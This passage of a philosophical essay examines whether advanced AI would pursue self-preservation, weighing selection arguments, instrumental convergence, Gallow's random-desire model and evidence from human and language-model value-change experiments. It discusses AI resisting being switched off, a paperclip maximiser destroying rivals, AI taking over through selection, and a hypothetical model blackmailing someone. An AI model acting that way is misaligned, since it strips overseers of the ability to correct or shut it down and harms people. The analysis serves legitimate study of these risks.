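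Freestone makes an inference much like the one Nozick criticised. He says that an agent can perpetuate itself without pursuing any other goal, but can't pursue another goal without perpetuating itself, so self-perpetuation must be the final goal. The premise is roughly true, though an agent can finish a short task and then stop existing. But it fits just as well with the opposite view, that agents perpetuate themselves because they want something else. A person can own a car without going anywhere, and can't drive to the sea without one, but the car is still a means to the trip.

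### What selection would do to paperclip makers

Even if agents don't want survival now, competition might eventually leave only agents that do. Berglas imagines several superintelligent paperclip makers, one of which loses its goal through a programming error and then tries only to exist. It no longer wastes resources on paperclips, so over time it displaces the others. He compares giving an AI a goal to balancing a pencil on its point, because a skilful person might keep the pencil balanced for a long time, but eventually it will fall and won't right itself.

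The arithmetic of selection makes this look convincing. Suppose there are two equally common types of machine that copy themselves. The "survivors" multiply by 1.05 in each generation. The "clippers" spend part of their resources on paperclips and multiply by 1.00, so they only replace themselves. After $n$ generations, the survivors' share of the population is

$$\frac{1.05^n}{1.05^n + 1.00^n}.$$

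| Generations | Survivors | Clippers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 20 | 73% | 27% |
| 50 | 92% | 8% |
| 100 | 99% | 1% |

A 5% difference per generation is therefore enough for one type to take over almost completely. After about 283 generations, even a single survivor among a million clippers would have as many descendants as there were clippers. No machine has to reason about its goals or change its mind for this to happen.

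But the calculation depends on the machines copying themselves, on the copies inheriting their type, and on the two types competing. If a coin toss decided whether each new copy was a survivor or a clipper, the population would go back to half and half every generation, whatever the growth rates. If there were plenty of room, the clippers' falling share would do them no harm. After 100 generations there would still be 1,000 clippers, alongside about 131,500 survivors. The clippers would be in danger only if resources ran short. If there were room for only 2,000 machines and each type kept its share, about 15 clippers would remain.

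The calculation also assumes that wanting paperclips slows a machine down. A patient clipper might make no paperclips until it had defeated its rivals, because it could make far more afterwards. While it waited, it would multiply by 1.05 like the survivors, and the two types would stay equally common. A commenter on the post similarly argues that a power-seeking AI would have an advantage over a paperclip maximiser that was impatient for paperclips. Selection acts on what agents do, so it doesn't favour either of two agents that do the same things for different reasons.

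A single machine that nobody copies has no generations, so the argument barely applies to it. Berglas concedes that natural selection would not apply to one AI without competitors, but he doubts that this situation would last. He expects such an AI to consist of many competing components. If it develops a better program for proving theorems, for example, the old one stops running and so "dies".

The example doesn't support his conclusion, because the AI chooses which theorem prover to keep. If it wants paperclips, it will keep the one that helps it make more paperclips. This is more like a farmer breeding cows for milk than like natural selection, and a farmer who does this for many years doesn't stop wanting milk. The argument would work for components that could spread through the system whether or not they served its goal, as a computer virus does. An AI might well have trouble with these,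 but it would have good reason to look for and remove them.

An AI could also act to prevent competition. Commenters suggest that the first paperclip maximiser would destroy rivals while they were still weak, and that it could keep synchronised copies of its code on several drives to protect its goal from errors. Others reply that a fixed goal would be a handicap in a changing world and that protecting it would use up resources. Both could be right, since an AI with a long head start could spare the resources, while one among many equals might not be able to. Miller and colleagues expect roughly the latter in a crowded world.

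Selection also takes time. We could guess that an AI that had travelled across the universe was good at surviving, but we couldn't say the same of a machine that someone switched on this morning. Even if Berglas is right about the distant future, a paperclip maximiser could keep its unstable goal for a thousand years and do a great deal of damage in that time.

### Survival as a means

Bostrom gives a much simpler reason to expect agents to protect themselves, which doesn't depend on copying or competition. He argues that an agent whose goal extends into the future will usually have an instrumental reason to survive, even if it doesn't value survival for its own sake.

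The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro had already argued that advanced AI systems would tend to have certain "basic drives" unless their designers counteracted them. Bostrom accepts the idea but dislikes the word "drive", because it suggests an urge that the agent feels and might resist. He points out that most people in modern societies have a reason to fill out their tax returns, whatever else they want, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

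How strong this reason is depends on the goal. Let $p_{\text{on}}$ be the probability that an agent's goal is achieved if it keeps running, and $p_{\text{off}}$ the probability if it stops. The agent has an instrumental reason to keep running when

$$p_{\text{on}} > p_{\text{off}}.$$

A robot that wants only to deliver some milk by noon has a reason to survive until then, but not afterwards. A machine that wants as many paperclips as possible will have a reason to survive for much longer.

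A commenter on Berglas's post describes a case that would show whether an agent wants survival for its own sake. A paperclip maximiser has turned everything within reach into paperclips, and the only material left is its own hardware. It would stop there if its goal were to survive, but if its goal were to make paperclips, it would turn itself into paperclips too, as long as it could complete the conversion and didn't need to guard the pile.

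### What random desires would lead to

Gallow's *Instrumental Convergence?* separates two claims in the usual argument. The first is that survival, resources and so on would be *useful* to an agent with almost any goal, and the second is that such an agent would be likely to *pursue* them. Being a billionaire would be useful to most people, but most don't try to become one, because trying would take a lot of time and probably fail. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* also treats these claims as separate.

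To find out what an agent would pursue, Gallow imagines a superintelligence, Sia, whose desires we don't know. He represents her desires by giving each possible future a random score for how well it satisfies her. Knowing one future's score gives no information about another's, and before the scores are drawn, every future has the same expected score. Sia then chooses whatever has the highest expected score, given the scores drawn.

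If Sia makes a one-off choice between two options, she is just as likely to prefer one as the other. This holds even if one of the options kills her, because she is as likely to prefer a future without her in it as a future with her in it. When there are $n$ options, the chance that she picks any particular one is at least

$$\frac{1}{2^{\,n-1}},$$

so if she has three options and one is fatal, she will choose death at least a quarter of the time.

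Gallow does find three biases in the agent's choices. The agent is somewhat more likely to pick options that leave less to chance. In many decisions, it is more likely to keep its desires than to change them, which gives some support to the idea that agents preserve their goals. It is also more likely to pick options that give it further choices later.

The last of these can favour survival. Suppose that one future will follow if Sia lets someone switch her off, and that she can choose among nine others if she stays on. If all ten futures are scored at random, the first has a one in ten chance of scoring highest. She will accept being switched off only if it does, so she stays on 90% of the time.

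But Gallow shows that the same bias can lead Sia to risk her life. Suppose she can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one in six chance of dying. If she survives, she gets the same choice again, for at most ten rounds. She has eleven possible plans, since she can take the safe option in any of the ten rounds or never take it. Ten of these plans begin with pulling the trigger, so if each plan is equally likely to be her favourite, there is a 91% chance that she will pull it. He concludes that a bias towards having more choices is not a bias towards staying alive, and that whether Sia protects herself depends heavily on the details of her situation.

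One commenter argues that this reasoning compares individual plans, when it should consider together all the plans that begin in a certain way. Any two plans may be equally likely to come out ahead, just as any two lottery tickets are equally likely to win, but someone who buys 99 of the 100 tickets will almost certainly beat someone who buys one. If improving her technology lets Sia reach many more futures, then her favourite future is probably among those she can reach only by improving it. Gallow replies that plans of this kind also leave more to chance, which makes Sia less likely to choose them, and that he doesn't know which effect would be larger. The commenter's point seems right, so the equal odds between individual plans are weak evidence against instrumental convergence.

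A more basic problem is that nobody has desires like Sia's. If her scores are independent, she might love a future with a million paperclips and hate one that is identical except that a leaf falls slightly further to the left. An agent that wants paperclips likes futures with many paperclips and gives similar scores to similar futures. Gallow acknowledges that an AI trained for a task may be more likely to want to do that task than something random, but sets this aside because he is granting his opponents' assumptions. His results show that we can't derive self-preservation from instrumental rationality alone. We also need to assume something about the agent's goals, and the case is much stronger if those goals are large and extend far into the future.

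### What it takes to promote a goal

Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, questions a different part of the argument. He focuses on the worry that a superintelligence would try to acquire extreme amounts of physical resources, and sets out the reasoning like this:

1. An agent has an instrumental reason to do something if and only if doing it promotes one of the agent's goals.
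2. Acquiring extreme amounts of resources promotes almost any goal a superintelligent agent might have.
3. So almost any superintelligent agent has an instrumental reason to acquire them.

He accepts the first premise. Someone who wants to stay dry has a reason to put up an umbrella, but not if the umbrella is full of holes, because putting it up wouldn't promote the goal. He thinks the second premise is the problem, because whether it is true depends on what "promotes" means. On probabilistic accounts, an act promotes a goal by making the goal more likely to be achieved. On another kind of account, promotion is a matter of "fit". He argues that neither kind supports the second premise and that both undermine the frightening conclusion.

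Even on the simpler, probabilistic idea, whether survival promotes a goal depends on what we compare survival with. Suppose a machine's goal has a 90% chance of success if the machine keeps running, a 10% chance if someone turns it off, and a 99% chance if it hands its work over to a better machine and shuts down. Continuing to run raises the chance of success compared with being turned off, but lowers it compared with handing over the work.

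Sharadin's conclusion that arguments from instrumental convergence give us no reason to be scared seems too strong for survival. We can predict what the machine will do without defining promotion, by assuming that it picks the option most likely to succeed. It will shut down if it can hand its work over, and try to keep running if the only alternative is being turned off. But he is right to ask for more precision. "Almost any agent has *some* reason to acquire resources" is a much weaker claim than "almost any agent will acquire as many as it can", since an agent can have a reason to do something and a better reason not to.

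### Why two evolutionary views predict opposite things

Berglas and Heylighen both reject the orthogonality thesis on evolutionary grounds, but they expect different things from AI. Berglas expects AI systems to eventually drop the goals people give them and compete for computing power. He doubts they would have any motive for altruism, since they would have no children or tribe. Heylighen thinks AI systems have no wish to dominate anyone, because they never had to compete for food or mates.

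Berglas and Heylighen are closer in their views of how things work now. Berglas says programs currently survive by attracting money and support from people, much as pigs survive as a species by being fat. Heylighen says technologies are under pressure to be useful, so chatbots are more likely to flatter their users than to fight them.

Berglas and Heylighen disagree about what will decide which AI systems exist in the future. Berglas assumes that people will lose control, and that the systems best at acquiring hardware will then spread. Heylighen assumes that people will keep choosing the systems they find useful. He warns against letting AI agents replicate on their own, because if the copies varied, the ones that spread fastest could take over like a computer virus and compete with people for electricity. So he would probably predict much the same as Berglas if he accepted Berglas's assumptions.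 We can't use evolutionary theory to determine which assumptions are correct, because that depends on who will control the copying.

Even an AI that people selected for usefulness might protect itself to finish a useful task, without needing an evolved urge to survive. Heylighen therefore needs a separate answer to the argument for instrumental convergence, and he bases it on what AI researchers call the frame problem.

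The problem is that there are far too many possible courses of action to examine them all. In chess, a player has about 30 possible moves at each turn, and a game lasts about 60 turns, so there are about

$$30^{60} \approx 4 \times 10^{88}$$

possible sequences of moves. There are $10^{2000}$ ways to write a 500-word answer using a vocabulary of 10,000 words. No computer could check them all, even if it used every particle in the universe. An intelligent agent therefore has to ignore nearly everything and concentrate on what is relevant. Heylighen thinks that values do this work in animals and language models, and that an agent that cared only about paperclips would get lost among the possibilities. It couldn't even list everything that might interfere with paperclip production, from termites and sunspots to nesting birds.

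He is right that no agent can plan by checking every possible future, and some descriptions of paperclip maximisers do make planning sound too easy. But his own chess example shows why the objection fails. Chess programs have only one goal, to win, and they play better than any human without examining $10^{88}$ sequences. They use rough estimates of how good a position is to focus on promising moves. A program may treat a queen as very valuable, but only because having a queen tends to lead to winning. These estimates are instrumental values, and the program needs no other final goal to use them.

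Heylighen could fairly object that chess is a small, closed world and that rules of thumb from chess programs are useless elsewhere. In a more complicated world, a paperclip maximiser would need a huge number of rules of thumb about machines, weather and people. But it could learn these by finding out what leads to more paperclips, or by reading what people have written about factories. To predict what people will do, it would have to know that they care about their children, but it wouldn't have to care about their children itself.

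The long list of possible obstacles isn't a serious difficulty either. A factory manager can't list everything that could go wrong, but she still installs sprinklers and buys insurance. Similarly, an agent can't eliminate every threat to its existence, but it can deal with the few most likely ones. Someone reaching for the off switch would be fairly easy to notice.

The argument is stronger as a claim about language models in particular. Heylighen says that a model produces each step of a plan because it is a plausible continuation of the text so far, and that people rarely write in favour of murder or theft. A model asked to design a paperclip factory is therefore very unlikely to suggest using human bodies as raw material. This seems right for that example, but people have also written many thrillers, war histories and crime reports in which someone lies, steals or kills to get past an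 obstacle. In some contexts, a harmful step may be what a reader would expect next.

Heylighen describes a model that learns its user is about to lose his job and looks for incriminating information to blackmail the user's boss into keeping him. He expects guardrails, meaning training that teaches a model to refuse unethical actions, to prevent such obvious wrongs. Guardrails may work, but they wouldn't be necessary here if learning from human writing had already made the idea of blackmail too implausible to arise.

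## What studies of people show about reasoning and ends

Suppose a student reads an argument against eating meat and stops buying bacon. The argument has changed what she does, but it may not have changed any of her final ends. If she already hated cruelty and has just learned how farms keep pigs, giving up bacon is only a new means to an end she already had.

To show that reasoning changed someone's final ends, researchers would need evidence that, after reading an argument, the person cares about something for its own sake that they didn't care about before. Researchers would have to compare that person with similar people who never read the argument, and rule out other causes, such as a distressing film or a likeable teacher. The change should also last and affect the person's conduct, since ticking a box on a questionnaire is easy. The best experiments record conduct carefully but measure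 very little about what people value for its own sake.

### A fifty-minute class on eating meat

In *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) describe what they believe is the first controlled experiment to find that ordinary university ethics classes change students' behavior outside the classroom. Beforehand, Cokelet and Singer had expected the students to buy less meat, while Schwitzgebel had expected no detectable difference.

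The experiment took place in 2017 in four large introductory courses at the University of California, Riverside. For one week, about half of the discussion groups studied the ethics of eating meat and the others studied charity. Students in the meat groups read a ten-page essay by the philosopher James Rachels, who argues that factory farming causes a great deal of suffering and that enjoying the taste of meat isn't a good enough reason to cause it. They discussed the essay for fifty minutes and could watch a short film with footage from factory farms.

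The analysis covered 1,143 students. About a week after the class, 43% of those in the meat groups who answered a questionnaire agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% in the charity groups. On the underlying seven-point scale, the difference was about a third of a standard deviation. The researchers also obtained 13,642 campus food receipts for 495 of the students.

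*Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2023) reports a second experiment, in which 730 students read and discussed Rachels's essay and about half also watched the film in class. The share who agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 37% at the start of term to 54% after the class. No untreated group answered the questionnaire this time, so something else may have caused part of the rise. The researchers also compared the food purchases of 113 of these students with those of 226 students who weren't taking the courses.

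The table gives the share of purchases that contained meat, leaving out anything under $4.99 because most of those were snacks and drinks.

| Group | Before the class | After the class |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, charity | 51.6% | 51.9% |
| First experiment, meat | 51.6% | 45.3% |
| Second experiment, not in the courses | 52.0% | 53.0% |
| Second experiment, meat | 50.7% | 41.8% |

These are large changes for a single class, though hardly anyone became a vegetarian. In the first experiment, the researchers could identify only one student who clearly had, and the drop came from many people eating slightly less meat.

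Another test in the first experiment found no clear difference between the groups. The researchers gave students a $10 voucher for a campus restaurant, but only a third redeemed it. Among those who did, about 10% in each group chose something without meat. With so few purchases, this result can't rule out a difference of up to about six percentage points, which is close to the drop found in the receipts.

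The researchers also couldn't assign students to groups entirely at random. In the spring, they controlled enrolment to spread students across most of the paired groups more or less by chance, but they couldn't do this in the autumn. The teaching assistants chose which topic to teach, and everyone who taught the meat classes was a vegetarian. In the second experiment, most of the assistants ate meat, and their students cut down about as much as the vegetarians' students did, so a vegetarian teacher's example was probably not essential.

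### Did the argument do the work?

In the second experiment, students' opinions changed about as much without the film as with it. Purchases are harder to interpret. Across purchases of any price, the share containing meat fell from 30% to 21% among students who saw the film and from 30% to 25% among those who didn't. The smaller drop was barely statistically significant and is based on only 57 students. Reading and discussion may well be enough to change what people eat, but this is weak evidence for it.

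Even without a film, a discussion involves more than arguments. At the end of each class in the second experiment, students could anonymously pledge to avoid factory-farmed meat for 24 hours. The share who pledged ranged from 5% in one group to 79% in another, although everyone had read the same essay. One assistant saw a student stand up and announce that they would pledge, which seemed to encourage the others. According to Scientific American, Schwitzgebel suspected after the first experiment that social influence had mattered most and rational argument least, while his co-authors thought reason might have played a bigger role.

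If the argument changed what students valued, and this changed their lunches, the students who agreed with it should have bought much less meat than the others. In the first experiment, the correlation between agreement and meat purchases was only −0.13, so differences in opinion accounted for less than 2% of the variation in purchases. The correlation may be weak partly because the researchers had few receipts for each student. But some students may also have bought less meat without being persuaded by the argument, perhaps because meat had become slightly less appetising.

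The effect lasted at least several weeks, but the pandemic prevented the researchers from following students for longer. Schwitzgebel and colleagues also describe an experiment by the economist Andrew Jalil and colleagues, who gave economics students a class on the climate effects of meat and the health benefits of a vegetarian diet. Meat fell from about 58% to 54% of purchases, then returned to roughly its earlier level by the end of the year. However, a later analysis of more than 100,000 meals, following a similar talk, found a drop of 5.6 percentage points with no sign of reversing over three years.

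A Humean can explain these results without any change in final ends. Most of the students who read Rachels presumably already thought it was wrong to cause great suffering for a slight pleasure. They learned from his account of farms that eating a vegetarian lunch was a way to avoid doing that. Jalil's students learned how meat affects their health and the climate, which most people already care about, and they cut down too, so a change of about this size doesn't require a new final end.

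The data can't rule out this explanation, because the researchers didn't ask whether students already cared about animals. They could have asked students, before and after the class, how much farm animals suffer and whether an animal's suffering matters in itself. If only the second answer changed, the Humean explanation would be less convincing.

An argument can also push people away from its conclusion. The charity groups in the first experiment read an essay by Singer, who argues that it is unethical to spend money on luxuries instead of giving it to people in desperate need. Afterwards, they were about a quarter of a standard deviation less likely than the meat groups to say they planned to avoid spending heavily on luxuries. The researchers suggest that the students may have resented the challenge, or realised how much they would have to give up.

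### People who reason about ethics for a living

If thinking about ends tends to improve people's conduct, it should have improved the conduct of ethics professors. *The Behavior of Ethicists* (Schwitzgebel and Rust, 2014) combined 17 comparisons between ethicists and other philosophers, covering behavior such as voting, answering emails that seemed to come from students, paying conference fees and taking rubbish away after a talk. Ethicists fell short of the relevant norm in 20.8% of observations and other philosophers in 21.1%. Allowing for sampling error, the true rate for ethicists could plausibly be between 1.5 percentage points lower and 0.8 points higher than the rate for other philosophers.

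*The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (Schwitzgebel and Rust, 2014) reports survey replies from 198 ethicists, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other departments. The answers about meat show the clearest gap between opinion and conduct.

| | Ethicists | Other philosophers | Other professors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think regularly eating mammals is morally bad | 60% | 45% | 19% |
| Ate a mammal at their last evening meal | 37% | 33% | 45% |
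| Say they eat mammals at no meals in a week | 27% | 20% | 14% |

Ethicists were three times as likely as professors outside philosophy to condemn eating mammals, but only slightly less likely to have recently eaten one. The ethicists who had eaten meat could all have been among the 40% who didn't condemn it, so these figures don't prove that any ethicist was inconsistent. But when the researchers compared each person's views with their conduct across all the topics, ethicists were no more consistent than the other groups. The average correlation was 0.20 for ethicists, 0.24 for other philosophers and 0.16 for professors outside philosophy.

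Rust and Schwitzgebel (2013), in *The Moral Behavior of Ethicists and the Power of Reason*, take such results to challenge the idea that intellectual reasoning has substantial power over people's moral lives. The challenge seems fair, but it has limits. Nobody knows how these ethicists would have behaved if they had chosen another field, and people who find it hard to be good may be drawn to ethics. Studying ethics also doesn't usually involve much thought about everyday conduct, such as whether to leave a coffee cup in a conference room.

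Schwitzgebel and colleagues suggest two ways to reconcile the professors' behaviour with the students'. Professors may mostly do what their colleagues do, whatever they conclude in their work. Or, as students, they may already have made any changes that philosophy was going to inspire.

Researchers have repeated the survey in German-speaking countries and in China. Among 417 professors in German-speaking countries, ethicists again behaved no better on most topics. The exception was meat, where they held stricter views than other professors and reported eating less of it. Among the 368 professors who replied in China, ethicists and others did not differ significantly on most moral questions. Both surveys relied on what professors said about their own behaviour.

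The American results seem to show people judging that something is wrong without being moved to stop, which would support Hume. But Korsgaard could reply that the ethicists had a good reason to stop and that habit or appetite kept them from acting on it. We can't tell from the surveys which of them is right. The German-speaking ethicists who gave up meat don't refute Hume either, since they may always have cared about suffering and learned from their work that this was a reason to give up meat.

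### Experiments that set out to change values

Starting in the 1960s, the social psychologist Milton Rokeach tried to change people's values directly. He asked students to rank 18 values, including freedom and equality, and then confronted them with their own rankings. *Attitude Change and Values* (Brown, 1972) explains that Rokeach told students that ranking freedom high and equality low meant they valued freedom for themselves but not for others. He also told them that people who opposed civil rights had the largest gap between the two rankings.

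Rokeach reported that the rankings of students who went through this were still different more than a year later. He also found that they were more likely than a control group to answer a letter inviting them to join the NAACP, a civil rights organisation. This is some evidence of a lasting change that affected conduct, although few people would reply to such a letter in any case.

McLellan tried to find out whether students respond to seeing their own rankings, to seeing how their peers ranked the same values, or to the experimenter's explanation of what the rankings imply. McLellan randomly assigned students to one of four versions of the treatment or to a control group, and measured their values again four weeks later. This design isolates the effect of an argument better than the meat experiments do. But telling students that their values resemble those of people who oppose civil rights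 is partly an argument and partly a reproach, and it would be hard to separate the two.

McLellan notes that the basic procedure had raised students' rankings of both equality and freedom. If students had wanted only to be consistent, they could have closed the gap by ranking freedom lower. Instead, they gave more weight to equality, as someone who wanted to see themselves as fair would. Researchers later proposed that this kind of confrontation can change a value only in a direction that fits the person's existing self-image.

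This gives the Humean a strong explanation of Rokeach's results, which is that the students already wanted to be fair and he showed them that they were failing. Someone who thinks reasoning can revise ends by making them cohere can reply that this is how such revision works. A ranking can't settle the disagreement, because it records how people order their values but not why. A student might move equality up the list because she wants it for its own sake or because she thinks an equal society would be more peaceful.

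Arieli, Grant and Sagiv (2014), in *Convincing Yourself to Care About Others*, tried to increase the value students placed on benevolence, or helping other people. Across three experiments with 142 undergraduates, some did exercises about the importance of helping others and the rest did exercises about flexibility. The first group came to rate benevolence as more important, and the increase lasted at least four weeks.

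The researchers deliberately combined three methods: they had students persuade themselves, relied on the students' wish to be consistent, and used priming, which means exposing people to an idea so that it influences them without much thought. We therefore can't tell how much of the change came from reasoning. In other experiments, psychologists used priming alone to make people think about achievement, and those people solved more puzzles and were less helpful to the experimenter. Many priming results have proved hard to repeat, but if these are right, people can start acting as if they had a new value without any argument.

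Also, most people already rate benevolence highly, so the exercises may have only reminded students of what they cared about. A study could rule this out only by starting with people who didn't care about helping others at all.

### How stable adults' values are

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz developed questionnaires that ask people to rate the importance of about ten broad values, such as benevolence, security and achievement. Researchers who give these questionnaires to the same adults repeatedly over several years generally find that their values are fairly stable. Someone who rates benevolence higher than most people do will usually still do so years later.

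This suggests that adults don't often reason their way to entirely new values, but the evidence is weaker than it sounds. If everyone came to care a little more about benevolence, their ranking relative to one another would stay the same. The categories are also very broad. Nadia's final ends changed a lot when she gave up a concert career for teaching, but she might have given much the same answers about achievement and benevolence before and after.

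A whole country's priorities can change substantially. *Stability and Change in American Value Priorities, 1968-1981* reports that equality fell further in Americans' rankings than any other value during those years. Yet other surveys found that antiracist attitudes became much more common, although the people who held them had previously tended to rank equality highly. This makes it hard to know what the rankings measure. The reason they changed is also unclear, since Americans could have become more worried about their own security without caring any less about equality for its own sake.

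### Whether more intelligent people have better ends

If intelligence led people to better ends, highly intelligent people should rarely be psychopaths, who tend to be callous, manipulative and impulsive. If, as Railton suggests, moral and general learning depend on each other, we should also expect some connection between intelligence and psychopathy. Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, generally find that more intelligent people are slightly less psychopathic, with a correlation of about −0.1 or closer to zero.

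If the correlation is −0.1 and both traits are normally distributed, the more intelligent of two people picked at random will be the less psychopathic one about 53% of the time, hardly better than chance. So within the human range, intelligence seems to be a very poor predictor of whether someone cares about other people.

These studies don't test reflection on ends. Intelligence tests measure how well people solve problems, and someone can do that very well without ever asking whether their ends are worth having. Psychopathy scores also depend partly on impulsiveness and criminal behaviour, which aren't final ends. An intelligent person who cares about nobody may avoid crime because they know they would probably be caught. So a Humean can explain even the small correlation as better reasoning about means.

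## Experiments with language models on values and survival

Researchers can repeat an experiment on a language model as often as they like, but they cannot easily find out what the model values, or whether it values anything. Its stated values may be a poor guide. It could describe itself as honest because people usually recommend honesty, even if honesty had no influence on its answers.

It also matters which part of the system a value comes from. A company trains a model to predict text, then trains it further to behave as an assistant, and may add instructions that users can't see. The model often also reads a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, before a conversation begins. Rewriting the system prompt doesn't change the trained network. So if the prompt has little influence on what a model does, the model can rewrite it completely without changing its final ends.

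### Models that rewrote their own instructions

In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) gave six models tools for editing their own system prompts. Each model started with an empty prompt. It could draft a new one, test it in conversations with a copy of itself, and then either adopt the draft or declare that it had finished. If it adopted the draft, it began another round with that prompt, normally up to a limit of 20 rounds.

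The models worked under three instructions. The first told the model that it had no assigned goal and could do as it liked with the tools. The second told it to make itself happier. The third told it to make itself better and to decide for itself what "better" meant. Stroganov ran each combination of model and instruction three times, for 54 runs in total. The table shows how many runs ended with the model declaring itself finished.

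| Model | No goal | Happier | Better | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 9 of 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 9 of 9 |
| Grok-4 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 6 of 9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 4 of 9 |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 9 |
| GPT-4o | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 9 |

Anthropic's two Claude models always finished, usually within three rounds. OpenAI's GPT-4o finished in 11% of its runs. When Stroganov let one of its unfinished runs continue past the limit, the model was still rewriting its prompt after 101 rounds. He concludes that stopping depends mainly on the model, not on the instruction. This is true of the Claude models and GPT-4o, but GPT-5.1 finished every run in which it was given no goal and none of the runs about happiness. Each cell has three runs, so one different result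 would change its rate by 33 percentage points.

The six models were free to choose their values, and they wrote down similar ones. Clarity, curiosity and honesty each appeared in at least five of each model's nine runs, and no model listed deception, power or harm as a value in any prompt. This looks a little like the convergence that Michael Smith once expected of rational agents.

However, these three values were already in the first prompts the models adopted, before they had revised anything, so the models didn't reason their way to agreement from different ends. They probably started with similar values because their makers trained them on similar text to do similar work. Stroganov also asked five of the models about their values directly, without any rewriting, and each model's final prompts resembled its own answers more than any other model's answers.

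The wording also changed somewhat. Stroganov tracked words for honesty, helpfulness, safety and uncertainty, and in 22 of the 54 runs a model dropped at least one of these themes after including it in an earlier version of the prompt. Claude Sonnet cut one prompt from 269 words to eight: "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together." This version doesn't mention helpfulness, but that is poor evidence that the model had stopped being helpful, because Anthropic had trained it to be helpful before it had any prompt.

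Google's Gemini-3 Pro came closest to arguing about ends. When told to make itself happier, it adopted a series of characters and gave a reason for leaving each one. One was the Weaver, who enjoyed knotting threads together. The model replaced the Weaver with the Gardener on the grounds that a tapestry is dead because it doesn't grow. Elsewhere, it replaced the Gardener with the Resonator, citing a gardener's burden of managing everything.

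In one run, Gemini became the Gardener four times and the Weaver three times, so its objections to a character didn't stop it from adopting that character again a few rounds later. Someone who gives up an end for a reason should need an answer to that reason before taking the end up again. The repeats therefore suggest that these steps weren't reasoned changes of end, though any one of them could pass for one.

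### Whether the rewriting changed anything

When GPT-4o adopted its fiftieth version in the long run, it announced a "remarkable evolution". It had kept the same eight sections and mostly swapped adjectives, such as "Unbounded" for "Enhanced". Stroganov tested whether changes like this affected the answers a model gives, using a blind comparison:

1. Take a question that the model had used to test a new prompt.
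2. Generate one answer under the old prompt and one under the new prompt.
3. Ask the same model which answer is better, without revealing which is which.
4. Ask again with the answers in the opposite order, and count the verdict only if the model picks the same answer both times.

He did this for 76 comparisons from the runs in which models tried to improve themselves. Gemini-3 Pro is missing because Google had stopped offering it by then.

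| Model | New prompt better | Old prompt better | No consistent verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Grok-4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 20 |

GPT-5.1 more often made its answers worse by its own rating, without detecting the decline along the way. GPT-4o kept the same words for values through a hundred rewrites of its prompt, and in the sample it never consistently preferred an answer from the new prompt or the old one. If replacing so many of a prompt's words makes no detectable difference to the answers, the few words about honesty that remain probably don't make the answers honest either, so stable wording in a prompt is weak evidence of stable values in the model.

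The result for GPT-4o may reflect the judge as much as the prompts. If GPT-4o had guessed at random, it would have picked the same answer both times in about half of the comparisons, and the chance of 20 reversals in a row would have been about one in a million. It must have been choosing mostly by position. The answers may have been equally good, or its preference for one position may have hidden small differences that another judge would have detected.

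The comparison also measures the quality of the answers, not the ends they serve. A machine that cared only about paperclips could still give excellent advice about baking bread. The six models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may behave differently. Stroganov also used Claude to help write the paper, which he acknowledges as a possible source of bias.

### Coding agents with values they could edit

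A written value can have a large effect on behaviour if it bears on the choices a model has to make. Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026), in *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, had Claude Opus 5 write and improve programs for six tasks. In each run it worked through 15 sessions of up to half an hour. It began every session with the saved code and notes and an instruction file, but no other memory. The file contained one of four value statements, which the authors based on Schwartz's theory of human values:

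- Openness to change: prefer a bold rewrite to a small adjustment, and never treat anything as finished.
- Conservation: take the smallest step that is sure to work, and keep what has already proved reliable.
- Self-enhancement: beat the record that others have set.
- Self-transcendence: produce work that other people can follow and use, and take no more than a fair share of resources.

For comparison, some agents read only that they had no inherent values, and others read an irrelevant passage about pleasures such as the smell of rain on warm stone. Each condition had ten runs per task.

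In one task, the agent had to write a program that draws a fishing net around as many mackerel and as few sardines as possible. Every openness run scored higher than every conservation run. All the conservation programs searched for a net column by column, while all the openness programs used more flexible methods. Across all six tasks, with scores put on a common scale, a randomly chosen openness run would beat a randomly chosen conservation run about 79% of the time, ignoring ties.

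So these statements did guide what the agents built, but they were mostly advice about method, and every agent was still trying to do well at its assigned task. Wording mattered too. When Liang and colleagues rewrote the openness statement for the fishing task as a set of strict rules with the same priorities, the scores fell significantly. The new version was also longer, so its tone may not be the reason. Even so, an agent that had adopted openness as an end should depend less on how the statement is worded.

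In another experiment on the fishing task, the agents could edit their own values in each session and pass the changes on to the next. The table shows the average scores.

| Starting values | Values fixed | Values editable |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 571,927 | 557,242 |
| Self-transcendence | 559,474 | 548,128 |
| No values | 550,220 | 552,375 |
| Irrelevant passage | 549,616 | 542,313 |
| Self-enhancement | 546,739 | 540,794 |
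| Conservation | 511,544 | 536,851 |

The gap between the highest and lowest average scores in the table shrank about threefold, from about 60,400 points to about 20,400. Agents with quite different values can get similar scores, so the smaller gap does not show that agents with opposite values reasoned their way towards each other, as Ada and Ben would if something pulled them both towards 0.70.

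From a preliminary reading of the revised statements, Liang and colleagues report that most had become highly specific to the task and that they tended to grow to several times their original length. This might be specification, in which an agent works out what caution or boldness requires when drawing a net. Or notes about nets may have displaced the original advice, leaving the model to fall back on habits from its training.

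The scores fit the second explanation fairly well. Openness's lead over prompts with no values fell from about 21,700 points to about 4,900, and conservation's deficit shrank from about 38,700 to about 15,500. Both moved towards what the model does when its prompt gives it no values. The other groups changed by amounts that could easily be chance.

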